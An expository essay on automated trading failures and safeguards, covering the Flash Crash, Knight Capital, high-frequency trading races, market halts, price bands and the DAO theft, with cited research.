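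Trading resumed at 2:45:33. The price steadied, then rose, and by 3:08 was nearly back to where it had been before the drop. The mutual fund company's program kept selling until about 2:51. It had sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause, and it sold the other 40,000 more than twice as fast, in about six minutes, while prices were rising.

Many individual stocks got into worse trouble after the E-mini had begun to recover. Trading firms had set their programs to stop if prices moved too far, so that staff could check what was happening. At about 2:45 many of these programs stopped, and staff had to judge whether the prices were errors or whether some catastrophe had happened that they hadn't heard about. Many firms withdrew from the market. Others went back to trading by hand, but could follow only some of their stocks because volume had risen almost tenfold.

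Some orders to sell at any price then reached stub quotes, which are quotes far from the market price, such as a bid of one cent, that market makers post to meet a duty to quote both a buying and a selling price. Some shares sold for a penny or less and others for as much as $100,000. Over 98 percent of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 sold within 10 percent of their 2:40 price, but more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, were at least 60 percent away from it.

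That evening the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, agreed to cancel all of those trades. Anyone who had sold at 55 percent below the 2:40 price was left with the loss. The power to cancel trades also had a drawback during the crash. Firms told investigators that one risk they weighed in deciding whether to keep trading was that a cancellation could undo one side of a deal and leave them with a holding they did not want.

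The main share indexes, already down more than 4 percent, had lost another 5 to 6 percent within minutes, and they closed about 3 percent down. (The 9 percent usually quoted for the Dow's fall includes its losses earlier in the day.)

### Why a volume rule speeds up

Selling 9 percent of recent volume sounds cautious because it leaves more than nine-tenths of the trading to others. Such a limit was also easy to set. CFTC staff have described how an investor with a large order picks a trading program from a drop-down menu in a few clicks and can cap the program's share of total volume.

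The trouble is that the program sells faster when others trade more. If others trade 10,000 contracts a minute, the program sells 989, which is 9 percent of the 10,989 traded in total. The table shows what happens at higher volumes.

| Contracts others trade per minute | Contracts the program sells per minute | Time to sell 75,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 989 | 76 minutes |
| 20,000 | 1,978 | 38 minutes |
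| 40,000 | 3,956 | 19 minutes |

The last row is close to the 20 minutes that the real sale took.

The program's own sales can also make others trade more. If high-frequency traders buy each contract it sells and trade it among themselves four more times within the minute, each sale adds five contracts to the volume. The program sells 9 percent of the previous minute's volume, so it sells an extra 0.45 of a contract in the next minute. Traders resell those contracts too, and in total each original sale leads the program to sell about 0.8 of a contract more.

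If traders resold each contract 11 times, each contract the program sold would add 12 to the volume and lead the program to sell 1.08 more in the next minute. Each round of sales would then be larger than the last, until the program ran out of contracts or something halted it. It is unclear how close the real market came to this point, but traders exchanged 27,000 contracts for a net purchase of 200, which suggests a great deal of resale.

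The 2010 program sold fastest during the recovery because its selling rate depended on trading volume, which was still high, and not on price. A portfolio insurer stops selling when prices rise, because the gap between the portfolio's value and its floor widens again.

In *Remarks, Swap Execution Facility Conference* (2010), Gary Gensler, then chairman of the CFTC, said that once the order was in the program, "it was as if it was on auto-pilot". He compared the resales to a tennis rally, where the ball goes back and forth many times before anyone wins the point. The seller needed buyers who would keep the contracts for more than a few seconds, and trading volume did not show how many such buyers there were. A minimum price would have stopped the program as the market fell. Gensler asked whether brokers should have to set such limits on large orders.

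### The dispute over causes

The regulators' staff described an already weak market in which a large automated sale and other firms' programs quickly used up the remaining liquidity. Their figures support their view that the large sale was not the only cause. Between 2:32 and 2:45, longer-term sellers sold more than 80,000 contracts net, and the mutual fund company accounted for less than half of that. Longer-term buyers took only about 50,000.

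Kirilenko and colleagues studied the fast traders using the exchange's record of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, which identified more than 15,000 accounts by number. From the first three days, they picked out accounts that bought and sold all day but never held much. They classed the 16 busiest as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers, then compared, second by second, how each group's holdings changed as the price moved.

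When prices fell on 6 May, the market makers changed their trading pattern but the high-frequency traders did not. Together, the two groups never held more than 6,000 contracts net, so they could not have absorbed an order for 75,000 without fundamentally changing how they did business.

This does not clear the high-frequency traders of blame. They usually bought just before prices rose and sold just before prices fell, and a program that keeps doing this in a crash will sell as prices fall. In *'Flash Crash'* (2017), a short summary of the research, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that such traders "are not simply the electronic version of traditional market makers". The study also does not show that these sales caused the fall, because prices and holdings affect each other, and the researchers avoided causal claims.

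Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* offers another explanation, attributing the crash mainly to a breakdown of arbitrage between markets. Normally, someone selling many E-minis can draw on buyers in the stock market, because arbitrageurs buy the futures and sell shares there. If the arbitrageurs stop, the seller has only the buyers in one market, and each sale moves the price much further. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive". INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* proposes watching this arbitrage more closely, much as earthquake warning systems track the faster, milder waves that arrive before the damaging ones.

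CME Group argued that its E-mini market had held up better than the stock market. It compared how far prices moved in each minute and found that, at the height of the crash, the E-mini's range was at times only a fifth of that of SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. The regulators' staff instead compared standing offers to buy. At 2:45:28, these had fallen to less than 1 percent of their level at the start of the day for the E-mini, and to about 25 percent for SPY. But the E-mini had started with far more, so the two were left with roughly the same amount. CME Group's comparison also includes minutes after it paused E-mini trading, when the E-mini was already recovering.

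In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao at the request of the United States. Sarao traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London. American authorities accused him of spoofing, which means placing large orders to move the price while planning to cancel them before they trade. They said he had done this on many days, including 6 May 2010, and had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in November 2016, and in January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to a year of home detention.

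His guilty plea is strong evidence that he manipulated the market, but it does little to show that he caused the crash. By the authorities' own account, he switched off his spoofing program minutes before the market reached its low. His large false sell orders may still have discouraged buyers earlier in the afternoon, as liquidity fell. Kirilenko and colleagues could not have detected this effect because they had records only of completed trades, and a successful spoofer cancels his orders before they trade.

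### Five seconds and five months

In the last half-second before the pause, the E-mini fell by more than 1 percent, too fast for anyone to notice, decide what to do and act. The exchange still passed the timing test because its staff had chosen the limit in advance and its computers applied it.

The mutual fund company and its broker had much longer to act, because thirteen minutes passed between the start of the program and the pause. Someone with the authority to cancel or slow the order could have done so within a minute, but would have needed a reason. For the first nine minutes, that person might have seen only a large sale on a bad day, and the steepest part of the fall took only four and a half minutes. Wiener's warning that a switch is of little help to someone who cannot tell when to use it applies here, even though the program's calculation was as simple as multiplying trading volume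 by 0.09.

Buyers came back during the five-second pause, and prices then rose even though the program was selling faster than before, which is fairly good evidence that the pause helped end the crash. But there was only one such pause that day, and prices may have fallen far enough to attract buyers without it. Gensler asked whether an earlier pause would have been better. The market-wide halts that exchanges had adopted after 1987 required a 10 percent fall, so none occurred.

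The effect of a pause depended on whether it stopped everyone from trading. When the exchange paused the E-mini, nobody could trade, and new offers to buy had time to build up. In individual stocks, trading firms paused their own programs but the market stayed open, so orders from ordinary customers were matched with one-cent bids. Each firm was sensibly guarding against its own losses, but together these safeguards removed liquidity when it was scarcest.

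Officials needed far longer to explain the crash. The regulators' staff published preliminary findings after 12 days, and the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates the full findings to 30 September, 147 days after the crash. An advisory committee's recommendations followed on 18 February 2011. In 1987 the fall lasted for days, so the Federal Reserve could supply money to the financial system during the crisis. In 2010, prices recovered before any official could have known what to do.

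The delay in explaining the crash did little harm that afternoon, because Stop Logic could pause trading without anyone knowing who was selling or why. The SEC also acted before it had a full explanation, announcing halts for individual large stocks soon after the preliminary findings. But the right lasting remedy depends on the cause. Price limits on large orders would do little about spoofing, and prosecuting Sarao would not have slowed a program set to sell at 9 percent of trading volume.

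## Machine speed measured, and the brakes built against it, 2010 to 2022

In November 2010, six months after the Flash Crash, the SEC adopted the market access rule, which made brokers responsible for the orders their computers send to exchanges. Brokers must have controls that block erroneous orders and orders that would exceed preset limits on the broker's capital and its customers' credit. The rule began to apply in July 2011. About a year later, a large broker that believed it was complying lost $460 million in one morning's trading.

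### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. One of its systems received large "parent" orders and filled them by sending smaller "child" orders to the exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a change to this system went wrong on 1 August 2012. (Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.)

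The New York Stock Exchange was starting a programme for small investors' orders that day, and Knight had written new code to take part. Knight intended the code to replace a function called Power Peg, which it had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new code was switched on by the same marker that had once switched on Power Peg. Power Peg had originally counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to another part of the system and did not retest Power Peg, which from then on would keep sending orders if switched on.

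Staff began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and Knight had no written procedure that required a second person to check.

At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began e-mailing a group of staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these messages before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

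After the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg on 212 customer orders and kept sending child orders after those customer orders were filled. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. It ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. Exchanges cancelled the trades in only six stocks, where prices had moved far enough to meet standards adopted after the Flash Crash.

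Senior staff at Knight saw the positions growing as soon as the market opened. The shares were accumulating in an account with a $2 million limit. At that morning's average pace, the account would have passed the limit in about one second, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. Their monitoring screen lagged behind events and did not display the limits.

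The technology team looked for the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This made matters worse, because those servers then began running Power Peg as well.

In Boyd's terms, Knight's staff observed the problem almost at once but could not orient themselves. They could have disconnected the system without understanding the fault, just as the five-second pause in the Flash Crash worked without anyone knowing who was selling. But Knight had given its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect. It also had no control that compared orders leaving the system with those entering it, a check that would have shown 212 orders turning into millions.

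Knight had received a smaller warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to set live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that desk's system without checking whether others could fail similarly. In March 2012 its chief executive signed the yearly certificate that the market access rule requires. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the case, the first the SEC (2013) had brought under the rule.

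Knight's software was simple, but its speed turned a clerical mistake into a disaster. A limit connected to the software could have stopped the trading within seconds.

### Price jumps shorter than human reaction

Knight's staff could watch their losses grow, but Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013), in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, studied price movements too short for people to respond to. An earlier version, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), describes their search of American share prices from 2006 to 2011. They counted a jump if the price moved more than 0.8 percent in under 1.5 seconds, with at least ten changes in that direction and none in the other.

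They found 18,520 such jumps, more than ten per trading day across the market. Jumps lasting 0.1 to 0.2 seconds were about ten times as common as those lasting 0.9 to 1 second. For comparison, they note that a chess grandmaster takes about 0.65 seconds to see that her king is in checkmate, and that people in many activities need about a second to notice something and react.

The distribution of jump sizes also depended on how long the jumps lasted. Among jumps longer than a second, sizes followed a power law, meaning that each doubling in size made a jump rarer by the same factor. Price movements over longer periods often follow this pattern too. The sizes no longer fit a power law once the researchers included shorter jumps, and they took this as a sign that the market had entered an "all-machine phase", in which only programs set prices.

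Their explanation is crowding. In their model, each of *N* traders chooses among strategies that look at the last *m* price movements, and there are 2^(*m*+1) effectively different strategies. Fast programs have to be simple, so they look at little history and have few strategies to choose from. Suppose there are 1,000 traders. If *m* is 10, there are 2,048 strategies and most traders act differently, so their orders largely cancel out. By the formula for this case, the typical price swing is about 23 in the model's units. If *m* is 3, there are only 16 strategies, so more than 60 traders share each one on average. Many of them buy or sell together without intending to, and the typical swing is between 144 and 204.

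The model shows how simple programs could cause sudden jumps without following each other or reacting to news. But the researchers had no record of who made the trades and inferred the role of machines from the timing. They also noted that the ten stocks with the most jumps were all financial institutions, and suggested a hidden link with the banking collapse of 2008. A simpler explanation is that frightened investors were trading those stocks heavily while liquidity was low.

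Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, blamed American market rules instead. A broker generally cannot simply ignore a better offer on another exchange, but the rules protect only the best price on each exchange, not the offers behind it. A trader can use an intermarket sweep order to take the best offers everywhere and then the remaining offers on one exchange, even if other exchanges have better ones left.

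Golub and colleagues examined 5,140 jumps from four volatile months and found that sweep orders started 68 percent of them. On 7 October 2008, for example, Goldman Sachs shares fell 1.6 percent over 58 trades in less than 0.4 seconds. The last 57 trades came from sweep orders, and the price then immediately returned to its earlier level. The seller could have got better prices by waiting or by using more exchanges.

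In *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018) examined 5,529 jumps in the share prices of large American companies in 2007 and 2008 to see how many a single large order could explain. In about 60 percent of them, one order had moved the best price by at least 0.5 percent, which was most of the change required to count as a jump. A person could have sent such an order, so these jumps need not have involved programs reacting to each other. However, the data were timed only to the nearest second, and the orders may still have come from programs.

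The number of offers waiting in the order book also mattered. Braun and colleagues found 124 jumps in Goldman Sachs shares in 2008 but only nine in Apple's. Goldman's order book had many empty price levels, so an order of a given size moved the share price further.

Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, repeated the test for 2014 and 2021 with more precise data on 100 heavily traded stocks in each year. Using the earlier study's two-second limit, they found 585 jumps in 2014 and 1,564 in 2021, or about 6 and 16 per stock. The rate in 2007 and 2008 was about 6 per stock per year, though the samples differ. American Airlines alone had 444 jumps on 28 January 2021, during a short squeeze, when traders who had bet on falling prices had to buy shares back. Without that day, the rise is much smaller.

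In both later years, the spread between the best buying and selling prices tended to widen before a jump. Large jumps also tended to happen with little trading. Henrichs and colleagues think traders often cancel their offers, leaving gaps in the order book, and an ordinary order then makes the price jump across one of them. This explanation fits their evidence better than a chain reaction between programs, though they do not rule out other causes.

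Fast traders could still make a price jump better or worse once it had begun. Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues (2018), in *High frequency trading and extreme price movements*, found that fast traders helped on average, by taking the other side when slower traders rushed to buy or sell. The study found little evidence that fast traders caused the movements. But when several stocks moved sharply at once, fast traders used up more liquidity than they supplied. This is more worrying because the rest of the market can absorb a problem in a single stock much more easily.

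Desagre, Laly and colleagues (2019) studied crashes lasting up to 1.5 seconds in 74 Nasdaq stocks from 2008 to 2010. They found that fast traders' net trading significantly worsened these crashes, although they called the traders' behaviour ambiguous overall. Brogaard and colleagues' results were more favourable to fast traders, perhaps partly because they measured movements over ten seconds. A program that sells for one second and buys for the next nine could look helpful over the whole period.

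Prices can move too fast for people to respond, but these studies don't support the broader idea of an all-machine phase. Many of the jumps probably began with an ordinary order in a thin market, although people could not have stopped them in time whatever the cause.

### Races between machines

The fastest trading shows up in failed orders. When programs race to trade against a market maker's out-of-date offer before she cancels it, an exchange's public records show who won, but not the orders that arrived too late.

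Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading “Arms Race”*, obtained the missing messages from the London Stock Exchange. Their sample contained 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days in 2015, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*. They counted a race whenever several traders tried to take or cancel the same out-of-date offer at almost the same time and some failed.

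A typical share in the FTSE 100 index of large British companies had 537 races a day, or about one a minute, according to the 2021 working paper. The winner most often beat the first loser by only 5 to 10 millionths of a second, the time light takes to travel 1.5 to 3 kilometres. In about 4 percent of races, the loser's message reached the exchange slightly earlier, but small random delays inside the exchange's computers reversed the order.

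A person who needs a second to react takes at least 100,000 times as long as the usual winning margin. No human trader takes part in these races, so the programs are outpacing only each other. Six firms won 82 percent of the races and also lost 87 percent of them (most races have more than one loser).

Slower firms can lose money in trading races. Those outside the top six supplied 58 percent of the liquidity that racers took but did only 20 percent of the taking. Market makers charge everyone a little more to make up for such losses.

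Races accounted for about 22 percent of trading volume in FTSE 100 shares. The figure rises to 44 percent if messages arriving up to three milliseconds apart count as a race. The average race was worth only about £2. Spread across all trading outside races, the cost of races was about 0.005 percent, or roughly 50 pence on a £10,000 trade.

Aquilina and colleagues estimated that ending the races would cut the cost of liquidity by 17 percent, and that races are worth about $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide. They extrapolated the worldwide figure from nine weeks on one exchange, so it is much less certain than the London measurements. The firms spend heavily on cables, radio links and special chips to win races that mostly decide who gets the money. The manufacturer in Hayek's example needs to learn that tin has become scarcer, but would gain nothing from learning it five millionths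 of a second sooner.

The evidence on races is therefore little help in judging whether people are losing control of markets, though it does show that nobody can supervise this kind of trading order by order.

### Halting the whole market

The oldest brake is a halt in trading across the whole market. In October 1988, after the 1987 crash, American exchanges adopted a rule to stop trading for an hour if the Dow Jones index fell 250 points (about 12 percent at the time), and for two hours if it fell 400.

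The exchanges later raised the limits and shortened the halts, but share prices rose much further. A limit set in points became stricter as prices rose, though no one had decided that it should. On 27 October 1997 the Dow reached the first limit, by then 350 points, after falling only about 4.5 percent. Trading stopped for half an hour. When it resumed, the index lost another 200 points in about 25 minutes and reached the second limit, which closed the market early. The exchanges switched to percentage limits the following year.

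Under rules in force since 2013, a fall of 7 or 13 percent in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close halts US stock trading for 15 minutes, unless it comes in the last 35 minutes of the day. A fall of 20 percent closes the market for the rest of the day.

The new limits had their first real test in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread and governments began closing businesses. The index fell 7 percent on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March, and trading stopped for 15 minutes each time. The index never reached the 13 percent limit. A working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the halts had calmed the market and done no harm, though its members were partly judging their own work.

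On three of those four days, the index still closed more than 7 percent down. Investors were reacting to a real event that was getting worse quickly, so the pauses had no mistaken price to correct. The market reached its low on 23 March, the day the Federal Reserve announced that it would buy bonds without a fixed limit. The halts gave people time to read the news, check their risks and raise cash, but dealing with the causes took weeks and required institutions that act far more slowly than an exchange.

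**China's halts** worked much worse. From 1 January 2016, a 5 percent move in an index of 300 large companies stopped share trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent move ended it for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index fell 5 percent, trading paused, and the loss reached 7 percent within a few minutes of trading resuming. On 7 January, the loss reached 7 percent about two minutes after the pause, and the exchanges closed within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the rule from the next day, after four trading days.

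Many economists blamed the magnet effect, in which an approaching halt makes people sell sooner. Suppose three funds each plan to sell $100 million of shares over an afternoon. The index is down 6 percent, and trading will stop for the day if the loss reaches 7 percent. A fund that sells slowly may get better prices, but it may also be unable to finish selling until the next day. Each fund therefore sensibly sells everything at once, and their combined $300 million of sales pushes the loss to 7 percent and causes the halt they feared.

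This mechanism differs from portfolio insurance, where funds sell because prices have already fallen. It can also operate without computers. Many Chinese investors were individuals who could anticipate the 7 percent limit as well as any program.

The case for the magnet effect in China is strong but not conclusive. Investors were also worried about the economy and the currency, and they expected a ban on sales by large shareholders to expire on 8 January. Share prices might have fallen by 7 percent on both days even without any rule. But the second fall was unusually fast, as one would expect if investors had learned on 4 January what came after the first pause.

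The distance between the limits probably mattered a great deal. After the first pause, a further fall of only two percentage points closed the Chinese market for the day, compared with thirteen in the United States. An American investor in March 2020 who missed the chance to sell before a halt could expect another chance 15 minutes later.

### Price bands and the morning of 24 August 2015

Price bands pause trading in individual stocks. For most large American companies, the bands lie 5 percent above and below the stock's recent average price. They are wider for other stocks and at certain times of day.

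The bands would prevent a repeat of the worst trades of May 2010, when shares sold for a cent. But most sub-second jumps are too small to reach them. The average jump that Braun and colleagues measured was about 1.5 percent, and fewer than 2 percent of jumps exceeded 5 percent.

On Monday 24 August 2015, after steep falls in China's stock market, investors rushed to sell when American markets opened. The price bands triggered 1,278 trading pauses that day in 471 stocks and funds. Most of the trouble was in exchange-traded funds, which hold a collection of shares and whose own shares trade like a company's. Some of these funds briefly fell by a third or more, although the shares they held had fallen much less.

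Arbitrageurs normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings, but to do this they need to know what the holdings are worth. Suppose a fund holds equal amounts of ten stocks and closed at $100 on Friday. Five of the stocks are trading 5 percent down, and the other five have paused or not yet opened. If those five could be down anywhere from 5 to 30 percent, the fund could be worth between $82.50 and $95. A cautious arbitrageur will offer at most $82.50, and perhaps less, because he can't hedge by selling the five stocks that aren't trading. If many arbitrageurs withdraw, an investor's order to sell at any price may go through at $60.

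The bands then slowed the recovery as well, which prolonged the false prices they were meant to prevent. A fund that reopened at $60 with a 10 percent band could not rise above $66 until the band moved up. To get back to $95, it would have to climb through five such bands, with a possible five-minute pause at each.

The pauses in individual stocks protected investors in those stocks but took away information that other traders needed. As with the trading firms' own pauses in 2010, some trading stopped while the rest of a closely connected market stayed open. American exchanges have since changed how they reopen stocks after a pause to allow more time to find a price that matches buyers and sellers. The SEC made the bands permanent in 2019.

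### Limits inside the trading firm

Limits inside a firm can stop an order before it reaches anyone else. Unlike a market-wide halt, they can stop one faulty program while everyone else keeps trading. Knight lacked a working limit at the right place in its systems. Citigroup had limits when it made a later error, but they were incomplete.

On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but mistyped the order, creating one for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The remaining $189 billion went to a program designed to sell the shares in pieces over the day, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. Share prices in several European countries briefly fell. British regulators, who fined the bank £61.6 million in 2024, found that the trader could dismiss a list of warnings without reading them all, and that the bank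 had no control to reject the whole order.

This was a better result than Knight's, because limits blocked more than half the order and a person who recognised the mistake could cancel the rest. But the amount that got past the limits was still more than 3,000 times what the trader had intended to sell. The bank had many small checks but no simple check on the total.

A kill switch is a cruder brake for cases that the limits miss. Unlike European law, the American market access rule does not explicitly require one, but exchanges began offering them to brokers after Knight's failure. People have since proposed kill switches for AI agents. At Knight, a switch would have helped only if someone had been willing to use it without knowing the cause. It would have stopped a system that handled about 1 percent of American share trading, most of it legitimate. Staff who expect to be blamed for a needless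 shutdown will usually want to investigate first, so a firm has to decide beforehand who may press the switch and on what evidence.

### Batch auctions

Halts, bands and limits do not stop the races between traders. The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed removing the reward for winning them. In a 2015 paper, they traced the problem to the way exchanges process orders, one at a time in order of arrival. Even if two traders learn the same news at the same moment and have equally good computers, one message has to come first, and its sender gets the whole prize.

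They proposed frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at once at a single price. Orders that arrive at different moments within an interval would count as simultaneous.

Suppose the market maker is again offering 400 shares at $50.10 when public news makes them worth $50.30, but now she has a program too. Her program and a rival's receive the news at the same instant. The rival's order takes 95 millionths of a second to reach the exchange, and her cancellation takes 100. On an ordinary exchange, the rival buys all 400 shares and gains $80. She could pay to become ten millionths of a second faster and avoid the next loss, but the rival could then do the same.

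With batch auctions, the news might arrive 40 thousandths of a second into the interval. Both messages then reach the exchange long before it matches orders, so her offer is gone by then and the rival gains nothing. His advantage helps him only if the interval ends during the 5 millionths of a second between the two messages. The chance of this is 1 in 20,000, so an advantage that was worth $80 is now worth less than half a cent on average.

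The auction also helps a market maker who fails to cancel, provided that she has more than one rival, because the rivals now compete on price. If one offers to pay up to $50.25 for the 400 shares and another up to $50.28, the second wins, and the price is at least $50.25. She sells for at most 5 cents a share less than the new value, instead of 20.

A pension fund would hardly notice a delay of a tenth of a second. The harder problem is persuading exchanges to adopt batch auctions, because they earn money by selling fast connections and data. If only one exchange adopted them, programs could keep racing on all the others. Traders might also prefer the certainty of an immediate trade. Some European exchanges run short auctions alongside ordinary trading, but Taiwan's stock exchange replaced its auctions, held every few seconds, with continuous trading in March 2020.

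Batch auctions would also do little about the more dangerous failures. Auctions held every tenth of a second would take place 27,000 times in 45 minutes, and Knight's faulty server could have sent unwanted orders to every one.

### The rules in 2026

The main American brakes are still in force. The SEC made the current rules for market-wide trading halts permanent in March 2022, two years after their first real use.

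| Brake | What sets it off | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| US market-wide halt | S&P 500 falls 7 or 13 percent | All share trading stops for 15 minutes |
| US market-wide closure | S&P 500 falls 20 percent | Share trading ends for the day |
| US price band | A stock stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds | Trading in that stock stops for five minutes |
| US market access rule | An order is erroneous or would exceed a broker's preset limits | The broker's controls must block it |
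| EU and British kill switch | The firm decides to stop | The firm cancels its unexecuted orders |

China has not brought back its market-wide halt. It relies instead on daily price limits on each share, usually 10 percent. No major market requires exchanges to use frequent batch auctions for ordinary trading.

The American halts and price bands cover the regular session, from 9:30 a.m. to 4:00 p.m. Many of the jumps that Henrichs and colleagues found came just after 4:00, when the bands no longer applied and market makers were cancelling their offers. So exchanges will need brakes designed for thinner markets when trading expands to 23 hours a day.

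## Markets whose rules run as code, 2016 to 2025

Cryptocurrency markets trade around the clock, and nobody can halt them all at once. Many of them run on a blockchain, a ledger that thousands of computers share and update by common rules. In a share market, a broker, an exchange official or a court can often intervene before a decision takes effect. On a blockchain, a program may carry out the decision within seconds, and the ledger has no ordinary procedure for undoing it.

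People wrote and directed the programs described below, most of which were simple. Their users had far less legal protection than investors in shares. These markets help show what happens when delay disappears, but they provide no evidence about what an AI system would try to do.

### Contracts, votes and one-transaction loans

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds assets and moves them by its own rules, without human approval. Two people who bet $100 each on an election could pay into a contract that sends all $200 to the winner once a chosen data source publishes the result. The loser can't refuse to pay, but if the data source publishes the wrong result, the contract automatically pays the wrong person.

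Some contracts manage a shared fund or a whole trading system, and their users govern them by token voting. Tokens are units that people can buy and sell, and each one typically carries a vote. A member proposes a change, often written as code, and if it gets enough votes, the contract runs the code. Shareholders vote similarly, but directors still have to carry out the decision, and a court can stop them. Companies also usually give the vote to whoever held the shares on an earlier date.

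Token voting can favour large holders over small ones. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance* combines a theoretical model with voting data from 2020 and 2024. It found that concentrated ownership slows a platform's growth, but less so when tokens are hard to trade. One likely reason is that nobody can quickly collect such tokens before a vote.

A flash loan makes it very easy to profit from price differences between exchanges. It lets someone borrow without offering any security, provided that they repay within the same transaction. A transaction can contain many steps, and the blockchain carries out either all of them or none. Suppose a token costs $1.00 on one exchange and $1.01 on another. A trader borrows $1 million, buys a million tokens on the first exchange, sells them on the second for $1.01 million, and repays the loan with a fee of $900. She keeps $9,100, if her own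 trades don't move the prices. If she can't repay, the whole transaction is cancelled, including the loan, so the lender takes almost no risk.

The same loan can also be used to get votes. Suppose the members of a fund have 100 votes, and anyone who deposits money receives new votes. Someone who borrows and deposits enough to receive 200 votes has two thirds of the total until he repays the loan. If a two-thirds majority can act immediately, he needs the money only for an instant.

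Programs also compete over the order of transactions. Pending transactions are often public, so a bot that sees a large purchase coming can buy first and sell straight afterwards at a higher price. Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues described this competition on the Ethereum blockchain in *Flash Boys 2.0* (2019). In the London Stock Exchange's races, the earliest message normally wins, but Ethereum's bots could also pay for an earlier place, and they kept raising their fees to outbid each other. The fees went to miners, whose computers at that time ordered the transactions and added them to the ledger in blocks. Daian and colleagues warned that if the order became valuable enough, miners would have a reason to rewrite recent blocks, which would make every payment on the ledger less secure.

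More recent measurements suggest that a few operators dominate. *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability* (Wu, Sui and colleagues, 2025) estimated that 19 operators extracted $234 million in 19 months from price differences between exchanges on Ethereum and exchanges run by companies. Three of them took about three quarters of the money. As in London, the bots mostly outpace each other, at some cost to slower traders.

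### The DAO, June and July 2016

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum. Investors paid in ether, Ethereum's currency, for tokens that let them vote on which projects to support. By June 2016 it held roughly $150 million. On 14 June, CoinDesk's *Leaderless DAO Put to the Test Following Ethereum Vulnerability* (2016) reported that a programmer had publicly pointed out a "terrible, terrible attack" on contracts of this general kind. It added that The DAO's vulnerability had reportedly been dealt with.

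Three days later, someone began to drain the fund. Investors could leave by splitting off with their share of the money. The attacker started a split and then repeated the request before the split finished, so the contract paid out the same share many times. Hacking Distributed (2016) put the amount taken at around $53 million.

The attacker could not spend the stolen ether yet. *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (Hacking Distributed, 2016) explains that The DAO's developers had deliberately made it hard to take money out. An investor who left had to move the money into a "child DAO", a copy of the fund, and keep it there for 27 days. The developers had not designed this wait to stop thieves, and it also trapped honest investors, whose child DAOs had the same flaw as the original. But the stolen ether was now in a child DAO too, so the attacker also had to wait. Ethereum's co-founder Buterin told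 users the same day, in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re: DAO Vulnerability* (2016), that the attacker could not withdraw it for about 27 days, even if nobody did anything.

Friendly hackers used the same flaw to move the rest of the fund, originally worth around $100 million, out of the attacker's reach. Meanwhile, Ethereum's developers proposed freezing the stolen money. On 24 June, *DAO Wars* (Szilágyi, 2016) announced software that let miners vote on a freeze. They would vote by raising or lowering the limit on how much computation a block could contain, and the software would check the limit about six days later. Miners who ignored the update counted as voting against the freeze. A freeze would give people longer to decide what to do, but it would not return any money.

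On 28 June, two days before the deadline, Hacking Distributed explained that the planned freeze would let anyone flood the network with demanding calculations for free. Miners would have to run each calculation before finding that it touched the frozen money, then discard it without being paid. Lange (2016) published an official warning, *Security Alert*, the same day. Miners quickly moved the limit back above the threshold, according to the DAO Wiki, and 30 June passed without a freeze.

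After thirteen days, the remaining option was a hard fork, a rule change that leaves old and new software with different versions of the ledger. The new software would move the ether in The DAO and its child DAOs to a contract that let investors exchange 100 tokens for one ether. In *To fork or not to fork*, Wilcke (2016) wrote on 15 July that "no decision is the right one", and that a poll of ether holders would set the default in Ethereum's main software. Futurism's *The Ethereum Hard Fork is Done* reports that 87 percent of the vote was in favour. Votes were weighted by the amount of ether behind them, and the holders of most ether did not vote.

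The fork took effect on 20 July, 33 days after the theft. Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that the fork moved about 12 million ether to the recovery contract and that roughly 85 percent of miners followed it.

Futurism gives the deadline as 21 July, which would mean the community finished a day early. The attacker may have needed longer, because Hacking Distributed estimated that turning a child DAO's holdings back into ordinary ether would take another 34 days after the first 27. People noticed the theft within hours but took about four weeks to agree on a remedy. They still acted in time because the wait was long enough for one plan to fail and another to replace it.

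The theft also did unusually little damage while they argued, because the attacker could not sell the ether. No innocent buyers held it when the fork reversed the theft. If the ether had traded normally for a few weeks first, a reversal would have meant taking it from people who had paid for it.

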